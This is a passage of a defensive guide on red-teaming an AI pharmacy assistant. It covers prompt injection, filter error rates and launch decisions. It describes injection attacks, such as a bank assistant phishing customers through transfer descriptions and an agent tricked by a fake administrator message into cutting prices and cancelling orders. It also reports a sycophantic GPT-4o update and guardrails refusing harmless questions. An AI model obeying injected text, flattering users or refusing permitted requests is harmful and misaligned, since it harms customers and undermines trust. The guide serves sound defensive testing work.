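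Feffer and colleagues then varied only the instructions in a simulation. They adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one specific harm than when they named a subcategory. Success rates were higher for instructions with examples and lower for those with explicit definitions of harm. The researchers conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery".

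Human testers may respond to instructions differently than an AI attacker does. The experiment also counted successful attacks, so examples that raised the count may have narrowed the range of attacks tried. Still, the pharmacy could easily copy the pattern by asking some testers to harm a customer in any way they can and others to get a refund on an order that has already been refunded. "Misuse the refund function" is less specific than the second instruction but more specific than the first, and may be the weakest of the three.

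Testers can find out in half an hour whether the assistant wanders off topic, but testing for refund fraud takes days because they have to place orders, cancel some and come back under other names. The work can also be unpleasant, since a tester may spend a week writing as a customer who wants to die. Ahmad and colleagues call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support for testers.

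### From a finding to a permanent test

OpenAI asks testers to record the prompts and outputs, the category of the problem, its severity level and the reasons for that level. For an agent, the record should also include every tool call and the version of the application, so that developers can reproduce the failure later.

Suppose a tester signs in to a family account and asks about recent orders, and the assistant mentions a teenage daughter's contraceptives. The chain's policy allows the assistant to discuss an order with the signed-in customer who placed it. Everyone in the family uses the same login, so the assistant has arguably followed the policy. Ahmad and colleagues write that teams regularly have to decide after red-teaming whether an existing policy covers a finding and, if not, whether to write a new one.

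A pharmacist and someone responsible for privacy would probably rate this one severe. The developers could add a line about discretion to the system prompt, but the model might not follow it. A more reliable fix is to remove prescription items from the order lookup results on shared accounts, so that the model has no access to them.

When red-teamers find a prompt that causes a failure, developers should add it to their fixed test set, along with several rewordings in case the fix only blocks the original wording. OpenAI did something similar for its image generator DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from the ones its testers wrote.

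A single failed attack after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. In a public competition in late 2025, attacks that had worked once often failed when the organisers tried them again on the same model. If an attack originally worked 10% of the time, developers need to see it fail 29 times in a row before the chance of that happening with an ineffective fix drops below 5%.

Old attacks also become less useful as tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in a collection from 2025, but a newer automated attacker succeeded at a rate below 4%. The permanent tests will catch an old failure if it returns, but developers still need people or programs to look for new failures.

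### People and automated attackers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on prompt-injection scenarios that people had already attacked in a competition, and it found working attacks in far more of them than the people had. The researchers caution, however, that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

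In an earlier comparison of people with an automated search, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, many people had tried each scenario, and the search had only one run.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people try to break protected language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, which may explain much of the advantage. Users who succeeded by hand were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 with automation.

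These figures don't come from a controlled experiment. People have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, which makes manual work look fast, and those who write attack programs are probably more skilled. Mulla and colleagues' recommendation to combine human creativity with automation seems sensible, but their data don't show a benefit from it. Users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Users may have mixed methods on the harder challenges.

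Automated testing takes less time and money per attempt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents its own testing system, reports 7,727 trials against one of Meta's Llama models in about three hours. A person making one attempt every two minutes would need more than 250 hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that the cheaper of two AI agents cost $18.21 an hour to run on an ordinary computer network. A professional tester's average salary is equivalent to about $60 an hour. But the best human testers investigated further after finding a weakness, while the agent tended to report it and move on, which once caused it to miss a more serious flaw in the same device.

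GPT-Red and the Crucible users worked towards goals that someone else had set. A program told to extract another customer's records will try thousands of ways to do it, but its attempts are less likely to reveal that families share accounts. The pharmacy could have people choose the goals and read the strange replies, and use programs to make the attempts.

### How repeated attempts add up

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

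1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Crucible's results follow this pattern. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they attempted. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, and the formula gives a 47% chance of success for that many attempts. The close match is partly luck, since the success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest.

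Real attempts are rarely independent. If the refund tool cannot pay out more than an order cost, the thousandth request for more will fail like the first. But attackers also learn from replies, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues found that an AI attacker given the same number of tries succeeded more often when it could refine each try based on the last than when it had to start afresh.

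The pharmacy's pass mark for refunds, which lets at most 1% of improper attempts succeed, has a weakness. If one conversation in 500 is an attack, the assistant faces 100 attacks a day. At a 1% success rate, it will issue an average of about one improper refund a day, with at least one on about 63% of days. The chain can afford that if refunds are small, so the limit on the refund amount protects it more than the 1% pass mark does.

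### Why text can trigger an action

An agent's model receives one stream of text containing the developer's instructions, the customer's message and whatever its tools return. It writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as "refund this order", which the surrounding software carries out. If a document in that stream contains an instruction, the model may follow it, and the software receives what looks like a normal request.

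Testers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Providers train models to give outside text less authority than the developer's instructions. This training lowers the attack's success rate, but the software still has no firm way to tell the two apart.

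*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a weakness in a bank's AI assistant. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the description of the transfer. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing attack. The account was written for the security company that tested the assistant and also serves as advertising, but the weakness is familiar.

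*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive figures, from the public competition of late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using business tools, including those for shopping and healthcare, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

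These rates overstate the danger from any one real attempt because competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The rates also leave out attacks that build up over several turns. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The competition also showed how much the source of an attack matters. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A developer who used them to test one of those closed models would get a perfect result, which would be no evidence that the model was secure.

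### Testing tools, data and irreversible actions

The pharmacy's testers should first list every place where an outsider can write something the assistant might read. These include obvious places, such as product reviews and suppliers' descriptions, and some that are easier to forget, such as gift messages and delivery drivers' notes. The testers then put harmless trial instructions in each place and check whether the assistant acts on them.

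The quickest way to check tool permissions is to test the tools without the model. A developer sends requests directly to the refund tool, using another customer's order number, an amount above the purchase price, or an order already refunded. If the tool accepts any of these, rewriting the system prompt will not make it safe. The testers can then repeat the attempts through the chat window, where the assistant may combine tools in ways nobody planned. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes an automated search across agents connected to many services. The search found 192 harmful scenarios, compared with 105 and 27 for two earlier methods, and covered a wider range of the available tools. In one case, information leaked during a 12-step billing task.

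To test for data leaks, the chain can put a unique nonsense word in each invented customer's order history. If one customer's word appears in another's conversation, or in anything a tool sends out, the data has leaked. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) recommends planted markers like these because a program can check for them with certainty, whereas models asked to spot security problems tend to report too many. A marker will miss a leak that paraphrases the data, such as "she takes something for depression", so a person should still read a sample of the output. A leak may also take several messages to draw out. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a user persuading an assistant, over several turns, to look up and disclose another patient's medical records.

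Testers should use the tool's log to check irreversible actions, because the assistant's reply may not show what happened. An assistant can tell a customer that it only checked an order when it also cancelled it. Where a person must confirm an action, testers should check that the confirmation screen takes the amount and recipient from the actual request. If the model writes the summary on that screen, an injected instruction can change the summary as well as the action.

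Assistants that remember earlier conversations need a test that spans two sessions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can store malicious text and act on it long after the original source is gone.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A developer can catch some of these problems on paper, before any testing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
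- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three within one session. An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check provided by the developer.

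Meta explains the rule with the example of an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam (A), open the inbox (B) and send a message (C), so removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

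Meta's other examples show the restriction that comes with each choice. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so it requires confirmation before making a booking or paying a deposit. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but its browser holds none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems, but it reads only material from approved authors.

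The rule is useful because it does not depend on how often a model resists attacks. It also has several problems, some of which Meta acknowledges.

People want agents that read outside material, know about their users and carry out tasks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. Meta accepts that some popular uses, such as tasks that run in the background, don't fit the rule well.

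Tired users may click through warnings without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "illusion of oversight". An agent with all three properties has almost no check on its actions if the person approving them isn't paying attention.

The Bunq attack seems to have needed only two properties, A and B, because the phishing message reached the customer in the assistant's reply. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply. In a pharmacy, though, misinformation about a dose could be the worst result.

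The rule's categories are unclear. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message that falsely appeared to come from an administrator, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. None of this required stealing private data. The Frontier Model Forum's version of the rule counts only private data under the second property, so a developer using it might have approved this agent. Under Meta's wording, approval depends on whether a price list is a "sensitive system", and two careful developers could disagree about that.

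### Applying the rule to refunds

The pharmacy's assistant fails the check because anyone can type to it, it can read customers' orders, and it can issue refunds. The chain could change the design in at least three ways.

| Design | Property it controls | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves every refund | C | Staff time and slower refunds | Tired employees approve whatever they see |
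| The customer picks the order and a reason from menus, and a separate session decides | A | No room to explain unusual cases | Customers choose a false reason |
| The assistant looks up orders but sends refund requests to an ordinary web form | C | Less convenient for customers | The assistant explains the returns policy wrongly |

If 1,000 customers a day ask for refunds and each approval takes a minute, the first design requires almost 17 hours of work a day. The second uses menus of valid choices, which can be more secure than free text, according to OpenAI's safety guidance. It works only if the customer makes the selections, because an injected instruction could otherwise cause the assistant to make them. The new session must also start without the earlier conversation and receive only the order number, price, date and reason. A gift message copied from the order, for example, would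 bring untrusted text back in.

A mixture is probably best. The refund tool can check in ordinary code that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the money goes back to the original card. Small refunds can then go through the menus, and an employee can review large ones. Customers could still lie about a damaged parcel, as they could before the chain had an assistant.

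The red team then attacks the new design by trying to refund someone else's order, split a large refund into small ones, and get the assistant to promise money that the tool will not pay. Such a promise moves no money, but the customer may have a screenshot as evidence that the assistant made it.

### How red-teaming goes wrong

A short exercise that finds nothing does not prove that an application is safe. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who makes eight attempts, the average for a manual session on Crucible, has a 92% chance of missing it. Testers also vary in skill, and 41.1% of Crucible users never solved a challenge, so a clean report may reflect the tester's lack of skill more than the product's safety.

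Red-teaming results apply only to the version that the team tested. For this reason, the organisers of the prompt-injection competition have kept repeating the competition with new scenarios and models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they ran it several times up to August 2026, and a three-week contest with large prizes now targets agents as companies deploy them.

Testers who resemble the builders tend to miss the same problems. A team of young, English-speaking engineers will think of many ways to extract the system prompt, but might not consider a grandmother who describes her tablets by colour. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy, and often neglects racial stereotypes, dialects and non-Western ways of knowing. The pharmacy could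 end up with an assistant that understands textbook Spanish but misreads the Spanish its customers speak.

Some problems found in red-teaming are never fixed. The team may file its report a week before launch, and the developers then fix whatever looks quick and put the rest on a list. Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers. A company working alone can at least give every finding an owner and a deadline, allow only a named manager to accept a severe risk, and ask the tester who found the problem to try to break the fix.

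## Testing filters and other safeguards

Developers often respond to a red team's findings by adding a filter, limiting a tool or rewriting an instruction. Any of these safeguards can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, so developers have to measure both kinds of error. Meta warns that no single guardrail prevents every risk and encourages developers to combine several, so they also have to test the combination.

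### What each safeguard does and how it can fail

The table applies the safeguards that providers recommend to the pharmacy chain's assistant.

| Safeguard | How it works | What to test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model what to do and what to avoid | Each rule, early and late in a conversation, in both languages | The assistant works out a child's dose that the leaflet doesn't give |
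| Restricted inputs | Limit a message's length or replace typing with menus | Very long messages, and requests that bypass the web page | The application cuts off the end of a message, where the customer says she is pregnant |
| Blocklist | Stops text that contains listed words | Misspellings, Spanish equivalents and innocent uses | A customer cannot ask about breast pumps |
| Input classifier | A trained model scores the customer's message | Harmful and harmless messages on the same subjects | The filter stops a parent who is asking about an accidental overdose |
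| Output classifier | A trained model scores the reply before the customer sees it | Replies with known faults, including wrong doses | A polite reply with the wrong dose gets through |
| Tool limits | Ordinary code restricts what a tool can do | Forbidden requests sent straight to the tool | The refund tool pays out more than the order cost |
| Human review | A person approves, corrects or rejects a reply or action | Known errors planted among ordinary cases | The reviewer approves a planted error |

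Apple trained its on-device model to follow the developer's instructions over the user's prompts. It recommends putting safety rules in those instructions, though it admits this is "not bulletproof". It also tells developers never to include users' text there. A pharmacy could break that rule by accident if it added the name on a customer's account to its assistant's instructions. A tester can register an account under a name that contains a command and see whether the assistant obeys it.

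OpenAI suggests returning text that someone has already checked, where possible, instead of generating a new answer. The chain could answer dosing questions by showing the leaflet's dosage table. This would prevent the assistant from misquoting the table, though it could still choose the wrong leaflet.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* warns that its safety classifiers do not run when an input or output exceeds the model's maximum length. A tester should therefore paste in a document longer than that limit, with a harmful question at the end. The application should reject the message or check all of it.

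A classifier scores a text, often once for each category of harm, and the application blocks the text if a score passes a threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes filters that let developers set a separate threshold for each category but check only the model's replies, not customers' messages. Google also suggests using a second Gemini model as a filter, with the developer's own policy as its instructions. It calls misses by this filter "extremely rare" but gives no rate, so developers have to measure the rate themselves.

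Some classifiers can check both a model's inputs and its outputs. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter model, recommends it for either or both. An input filter can stop a bad request before the main model runs, while an output filter can catch a harmful reply to an innocent question. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that an application may have to hold back a reply until the output filter has checked it. If the pharmacy's assistant displays its answers word by word, a customer could read a wrong dose before the filter removes it.

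Most of these classifiers look for harmful subjects and would not detect a wrong number. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's family of filters of the same name, which can also check whether retrieved documents support a reply. This check might catch an invented dose, but it would probably pass a dose copied correctly from the leaflet for the wrong strength, because that leaflet supports the reply. The chain's testers should include both kinds of error in their tests.

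Human review has an error rate too. OpenAI says reviewers need the material required to verify an output, so a pharmacist checking a draft answer should have the leaflet open. If the chain plants 50 draft answers with wrong doses among a month's ordinary cases and the pharmacists catch 45, they miss about 10% of wrong doses.

### Classifiers in specialised fields

Providers publish scores for their own filters, but developers can't easily tell from these how many customers a filter would block. IBM reports an AUC of 0.871 for Granite Guardian on harmful content and 0.854 on replies that go beyond their source documents. AUC is the chance that the filter scores a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It describes the filter's ranking across all thresholds, but the number of customers blocked depends on the threshold the developer chooses.

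In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how 19 filters from several companies performed in eight fields. They collected more than 150 safety policies, extracted rules from them, and used models with weak or no safety training to write examples that broke each rule. They then had a model rewrite each example as a safe one on the same subject. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe examples that each filter caught.

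| Filter | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 60.6% | 65.8% | 23.1% | 75.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 12.6% | 51.9% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a guardrail company, so they are not entirely disinterested. The test is also hard on general filters, many of which were never meant to enforce the rules of finance or law. ShieldGemma, for example, is advertised as covering only four categories of harm. Still, the low scores are consistent with Gehrmann and colleagues' finding that general filters missed most of the unsafe inputs in finance.

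A filter with high recall can also raise many false alarms. Kang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of a filter's flags that are correct. Those scores imply that about 43% of Llama Guard 4's flags in finance were on safe text. For Granite Guardian 3B, the figure was about 5% in finance but 37% on social media messages. Ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because the safe examples in the test were deliberately similar to the unsafe ones.

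A newer version of a filter can perform worse than an older one. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the examples that broke rules based on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, while Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. Kang and colleagues found that newer versions in a series covered more kinds of risk but could get worse at catching common ones. A pharmacy worried about leaked order histories would want to compare the versions on its own examples before upgrading.

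The eight fields don't include medicine, but Li and colleagues tested four filters on their own set of risky medical questions. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B each blocked more than 98%, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 46%. On harmless clinical questions, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% and ShieldGemma 1.3%. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the same small ShieldGemma model caught nothing in finance or law. The two teams used different questions and may have set the filter up differently, so its score in one field is a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

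By these figures, the small Llama Guard model would exceed the pharmacy's limit of 3% false refusals on health questions even if the assistant itself refused nothing. A block also leaves the customer without advice or a referral, and Li and colleagues' scores for safe, helpful replies fell sharply when a filter intervened.

Some newer filters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a policy that the developer supplies with each request. The pharmacy could give such a filter its own rules on doses and referrals. Artificial Analysis compared gpt-oss-safeguard with other filters on 7,232 prompts from three public collections, using a single broad policy of its own. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and had filters in the comparison, although Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The comparison scored only users' prompts, so it provides little evidence of how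 the filters would perform on models' replies. It also doesn't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard would follow a pharmacy's policy.

A developer can also train a filter. Google reports that its small Gemma model reached an F1 score of 0.80 after training on 200 examples from a public hate-speech collection, and about 0.84 with 800 examples. These are Google's own figures for a well-studied kind of text. The pharmacy would need its pharmacists to label examples, and would have to set some aside for testing.

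### Other languages

A filter may block more harmless text, or miss more harmful text, in one language than in another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's paper about its own multilingual filter, reports that classifiers can learn to rate text as more "unsafe" just because it is in a non-Latin script. Spanish uses the Latin alphabet, so this should not affect the pharmacy chain unless it adds a language such as Arabic or Hindi. The paper measures over-blocking and missed harm separately for each language, and the chain should do the same, because a filter that blocks far too much in Spanish could still score very well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

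The paper's outside benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, has roughly 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 17 languages, translated from English. Despite its name, it is separate from Kang and colleagues' dataset. The chain could use translated sets like this one to rule out weak filters, then test the rest on its own Spanish questions.

Testing only the languages that seem weakest would be a mistake. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of chat models in ten languages. In 22 of the configurations, attacks worked better in English than in languages with little training data. The study covers the models' own refusals, not separate filters. Severe mistranslations caused some of its most extreme results, which is a reason to have native speakers check the test questions.

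### Why the layers need testing together

In its session for developers, Apple compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The slices are the built-in filters, the developer's safety instructions, control over how users' text enters the prompt, and protections specific to the app.

The picture is reassuring if the holes are in unrelated places. Suppose the pharmacy's input filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the model gives a harmful reply to 5% of the requests it receives, and the output filter misses 20% of harmful replies. If the failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that get through is

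0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But the requests that pass the first filter are not a random selection. Many will be subtly worded, and the wording that fooled the filter may fool the model as well. If the model fails on 20% of these harder requests and the output filter misses 50% of the resulting replies, the share is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%

If 0.5% of the assistant's 50,000 daily conversations are harmful, that is 250 a day. If the layers together miss 0.1% of those, one gets through about every four days. If they miss 1%, two or three get through each day, even though each layer may have matched its expected score when the developers tested it alone. Using the same classifier on inputs and outputs could increase the overlap in what the layers miss, because both filters would have the same blind spots.

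Testers find the real figure by sending harmful requests through the complete application and logging which layer stops each one. This takes many requests because few produce a harmful reply for the output filter to check. Only five in 1,000 would do so in the first example and 20 in the second, so getting 100 such replies would take 20,000 and 5,000 requests respectively. Switching off the input filter produces harmful replies faster, but it also lets through easy requests that the filter would have blocked, so the output filter's score may be higher than it would be in the finished product.

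Testers should also disconnect each filter in turn to find out whether the application lets everything through or blocks everything when that filter's server stops responding. It may be reasonable to answer a question about opening hours without the filter, but a dosing question should probably go to a pharmacist.

False refusals also add up across layers. Suppose each of the two filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless health questions and the model refuses 1%. If these errors are independent, customers lose

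1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 4.9%

of their harmless questions. Every layer meets the pharmacy's 3% limit, but the assistant as a whole does not. Overlap helps here, because a question that two layers would both have blocked counts only once.

### How many blocks are mistakes

A filter's blocks, like a judge model's flags, can be mostly mistakes when real violations are rare. Take a filter that catches 90% of the pharmacy's 250 harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 49,750:

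- It correctly blocks 225 conversations.
- It wrongly blocks 995.
- Of its 1,220 blocks a day, about 18% are correct.

A stricter threshold can block many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If it raised the catch rate to 95% and the false-block rate to 3%, the filter would stop 12 or 13 more harmful conversations a day and about 500 more harmless ones, or roughly 40 harmless conversations for each additional harmful one. Artificial Analysis advises clinical and other high-stakes products to catch as much as possible and accept more false alarms. That makes sense when a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, but a pharmacy's filter may block a parent whose child has just swallowed something, which can be as dangerous as missing a harmful conversation.

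Filters can also wrongly refuse some groups of customers more often than others. Google says its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, at first gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups, because the same words often appear in abusive comments. A pharmacy can test for this with pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as whether a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets or with HIV medication. If the filter blocks only the second question, it is refusing the customers who most need a private answer.

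Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives false-refusal rates for several models. All of the figures in this table come from Meta.

| Harmless requests | Muse Spark 1.1 alone | With Meta's safeguards | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, 1,263 borderline or harmless requests | 4.8% | Not given | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity, in chat | 10.1% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
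| Cybersecurity, as an agent | 4.7% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Meta's safeguards nearly doubled false refusals when the model worked as an agent, and Meta says it is trying to reduce these refusals. The report's summary table lists 5.7% for what appears to be the chat test, but the figure in the detailed results is 10.1%.

Making a model safer does not always make it less helpful. On FORTRESS, a private test that Scale AI ran, Muse Spark 1.1's risk score fell to 12.3% from its predecessor's 20.2%, and its over-refusal score also fell slightly, from 6.7% to 6.2%. A developer who looked at only one of these scores could choose the wrong model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-refusal score, 2.1%, but the highest risk score, 29.8%.

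Meta counts a false refusal only when the model uses an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that". By that definition, an assistant that told every customer to speak to a pharmacist might have no false refusals. The pharmacy needs a broader definition that counts any reply that doesn't answer a question answered in the leaflet.

### Complaints from Apple's developers

Posts on Apple's forums describe how false refusals affect finished products. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer working on an offline camping assistant reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including some about purifying water. Another developer found that a test version of the software would not name the capital of France but would answer the same question about the fictional lands of Gondor and Westeros. Apple's staff apologised, said they were working to reduce false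 positives, and offered a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news.

A permissive guardrail setting does not always prevent false positives. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a snooker app in which the guardrails flagged the player Judd Trump. The permissive setting fixed the problem when the model wrote plain text, but not when it filled in the structured data the app needed. Developers therefore have to test a filter with the exact output format their product uses.

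*Foundation Models*, a post by a health app's developer, describes an app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data. The app had worked on iOS 26, but on a test version of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt. Loosening the filter made no difference because it was already letting the prompts through. Without a log of whether the filter or the model refused a prompt, a developer could spend days adjusting the wrong one.

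These threads do not show how common false refusals are, because developers whose apps work have little reason to post, and many of the complaints are about test versions of Apple's software. But released software can have the same problem. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a developer wrote that an update had made a published app refuse almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation".

### What the customer sees after a block

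Google notes that most popular chatbots show a canned apology when a filter blocks something. Apple says an app can ignore the error and show nothing if it was offering something unprompted, but should explain that it cannot process the request if the user asked for something. The app can also suggest an alternative. Apple's Image Playground lets people undo the prompt that caused the error.

The messages in real products are often worse. Developers in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* were told only that the operation could not be completed, with an error code. In *Shortcuts & On-Device Apple Intelligence*, someone who asked for a short screenshot title got a lecture about not assisting with "harmful, inappropriate, or offensive" requests.

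The message the pharmacy's customers see when a question is blocked should not accuse anyone, because it has to suit both the person who wanted to poison a relative and the many more customers the filter blocked by mistake. It could say that the assistant can't answer the question, give the emergency number, and offer a button that connects the customer to a pharmacist. Testers should trigger every kind of block in English and Spanish and check that the message appears in the right language and the button works.

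After a message is blocked, developers should also send another question, because if the blocked message stays in the conversation history, the filter may reject everything the customer writes from then on. They should test blocks during a refund too, since an output filter might stop the confirmation after the tool has already paid the refund. The customer would see only an error and ask for the money again.

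## Deciding to launch and testing again after changes

The pharmacy chain now has test scores, a red team's findings and error rates for its filters, and someone has to decide whether customers may use the assistant. Good scores are not enough to decide that, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

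According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fixed tests of an update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to back up their impressions, and it launched the update based on the test results and user trials. It later admitted this was "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

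If any hunch could stop a launch, the chain might never launch anything. But the chain could at least give a tester a few days to write questions that check a hunch.

### Who signs, and what they write down

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* tells developers to work out which reviews their system needs, such as legal, privacy, security and accessibility. It doesn't say who makes the final decision to launch. The pharmacy could let its product manager propose the launch and the chief pharmacist or head of privacy refuse it. Someone with a launch date to meet should not be able to waive a missed pass mark on their own.

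*Address unmet release criteria*, part of the *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asks teams to choose how to deal with each unmet criterion, document what they cannot fix, and have stakeholders reconsider whether the business case still justifies a release. AWS also recommends recording the final thresholds and the reasons for any trade-offs so that someone can audit them later. It warns readers not to treat the Lens as a compliance checklist.

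An outsider can check the chain's decision only if the chain keeps the exact version tested, the test inputs, the replies and the grades. An auditor should be able to take 50 dosing replies at random, have another pharmacist grade them, and compare the new grades with the originals.

### A decision with one missed mark

Suppose the assistant meets every pass mark except one. It got three of 1,500 Spanish dosing questions wrong, and the pass mark allows no failures. The chain's decision might fit on a page:

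| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Dated model version, system prompt 41, leaflets as of 1 November, current filter settings and tool permissions |
| Marks met | All eight in English, seven of eight in Spanish |
| Mark missed | Wrong dosage advice in Spanish: 3 in 1,500 (English: none in 1,500) |
| Open finding | In 4 of 400 attempts, the assistant promised a refund that the tool then refused to pay. Owner: head of returns. Deadline: 14 days |
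| Objection | A Spanish-speaking tester finds the assistant curt with older customers. Owner: head of customer service, who will have 50 test questions written before any wider release |
| Decision | Release to 5% of website visitors, with Spanish dosing questions going to a pharmacist |
| Mark changed | A transfer that reaches a pharmacist within a minute no longer counts as a false refusal |
| Signatures | Product manager, chief pharmacist, head of privacy |
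| Approval ends | When any part of the version changes, or after six months |

The chain considered four choices. It expects 2,000 dosing questions a day, 300 of them in Spanish. At the measured error rate of 0.2%, a full launch would give Spanish-speaking customers about four wrong doses a week.

| Choice | Wrong doses in Spanish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | None from the assistant | 50 hours of pharmacists' grading for a new test, on top of the repair |
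| Narrow the product by sending Spanish dosing questions to a pharmacist | Very few, if the transfer works | 15 hours of pharmacists' time a day, at three minutes a question |
| Have a pharmacist approve each Spanish dosing answer | About one every 17 days, if reviewers miss 10% of errors | 5 hours a day, at one minute an answer |
| Release to 5% of visitors, otherwise unchanged | About one a month | Each customer in the group faces the full risk |

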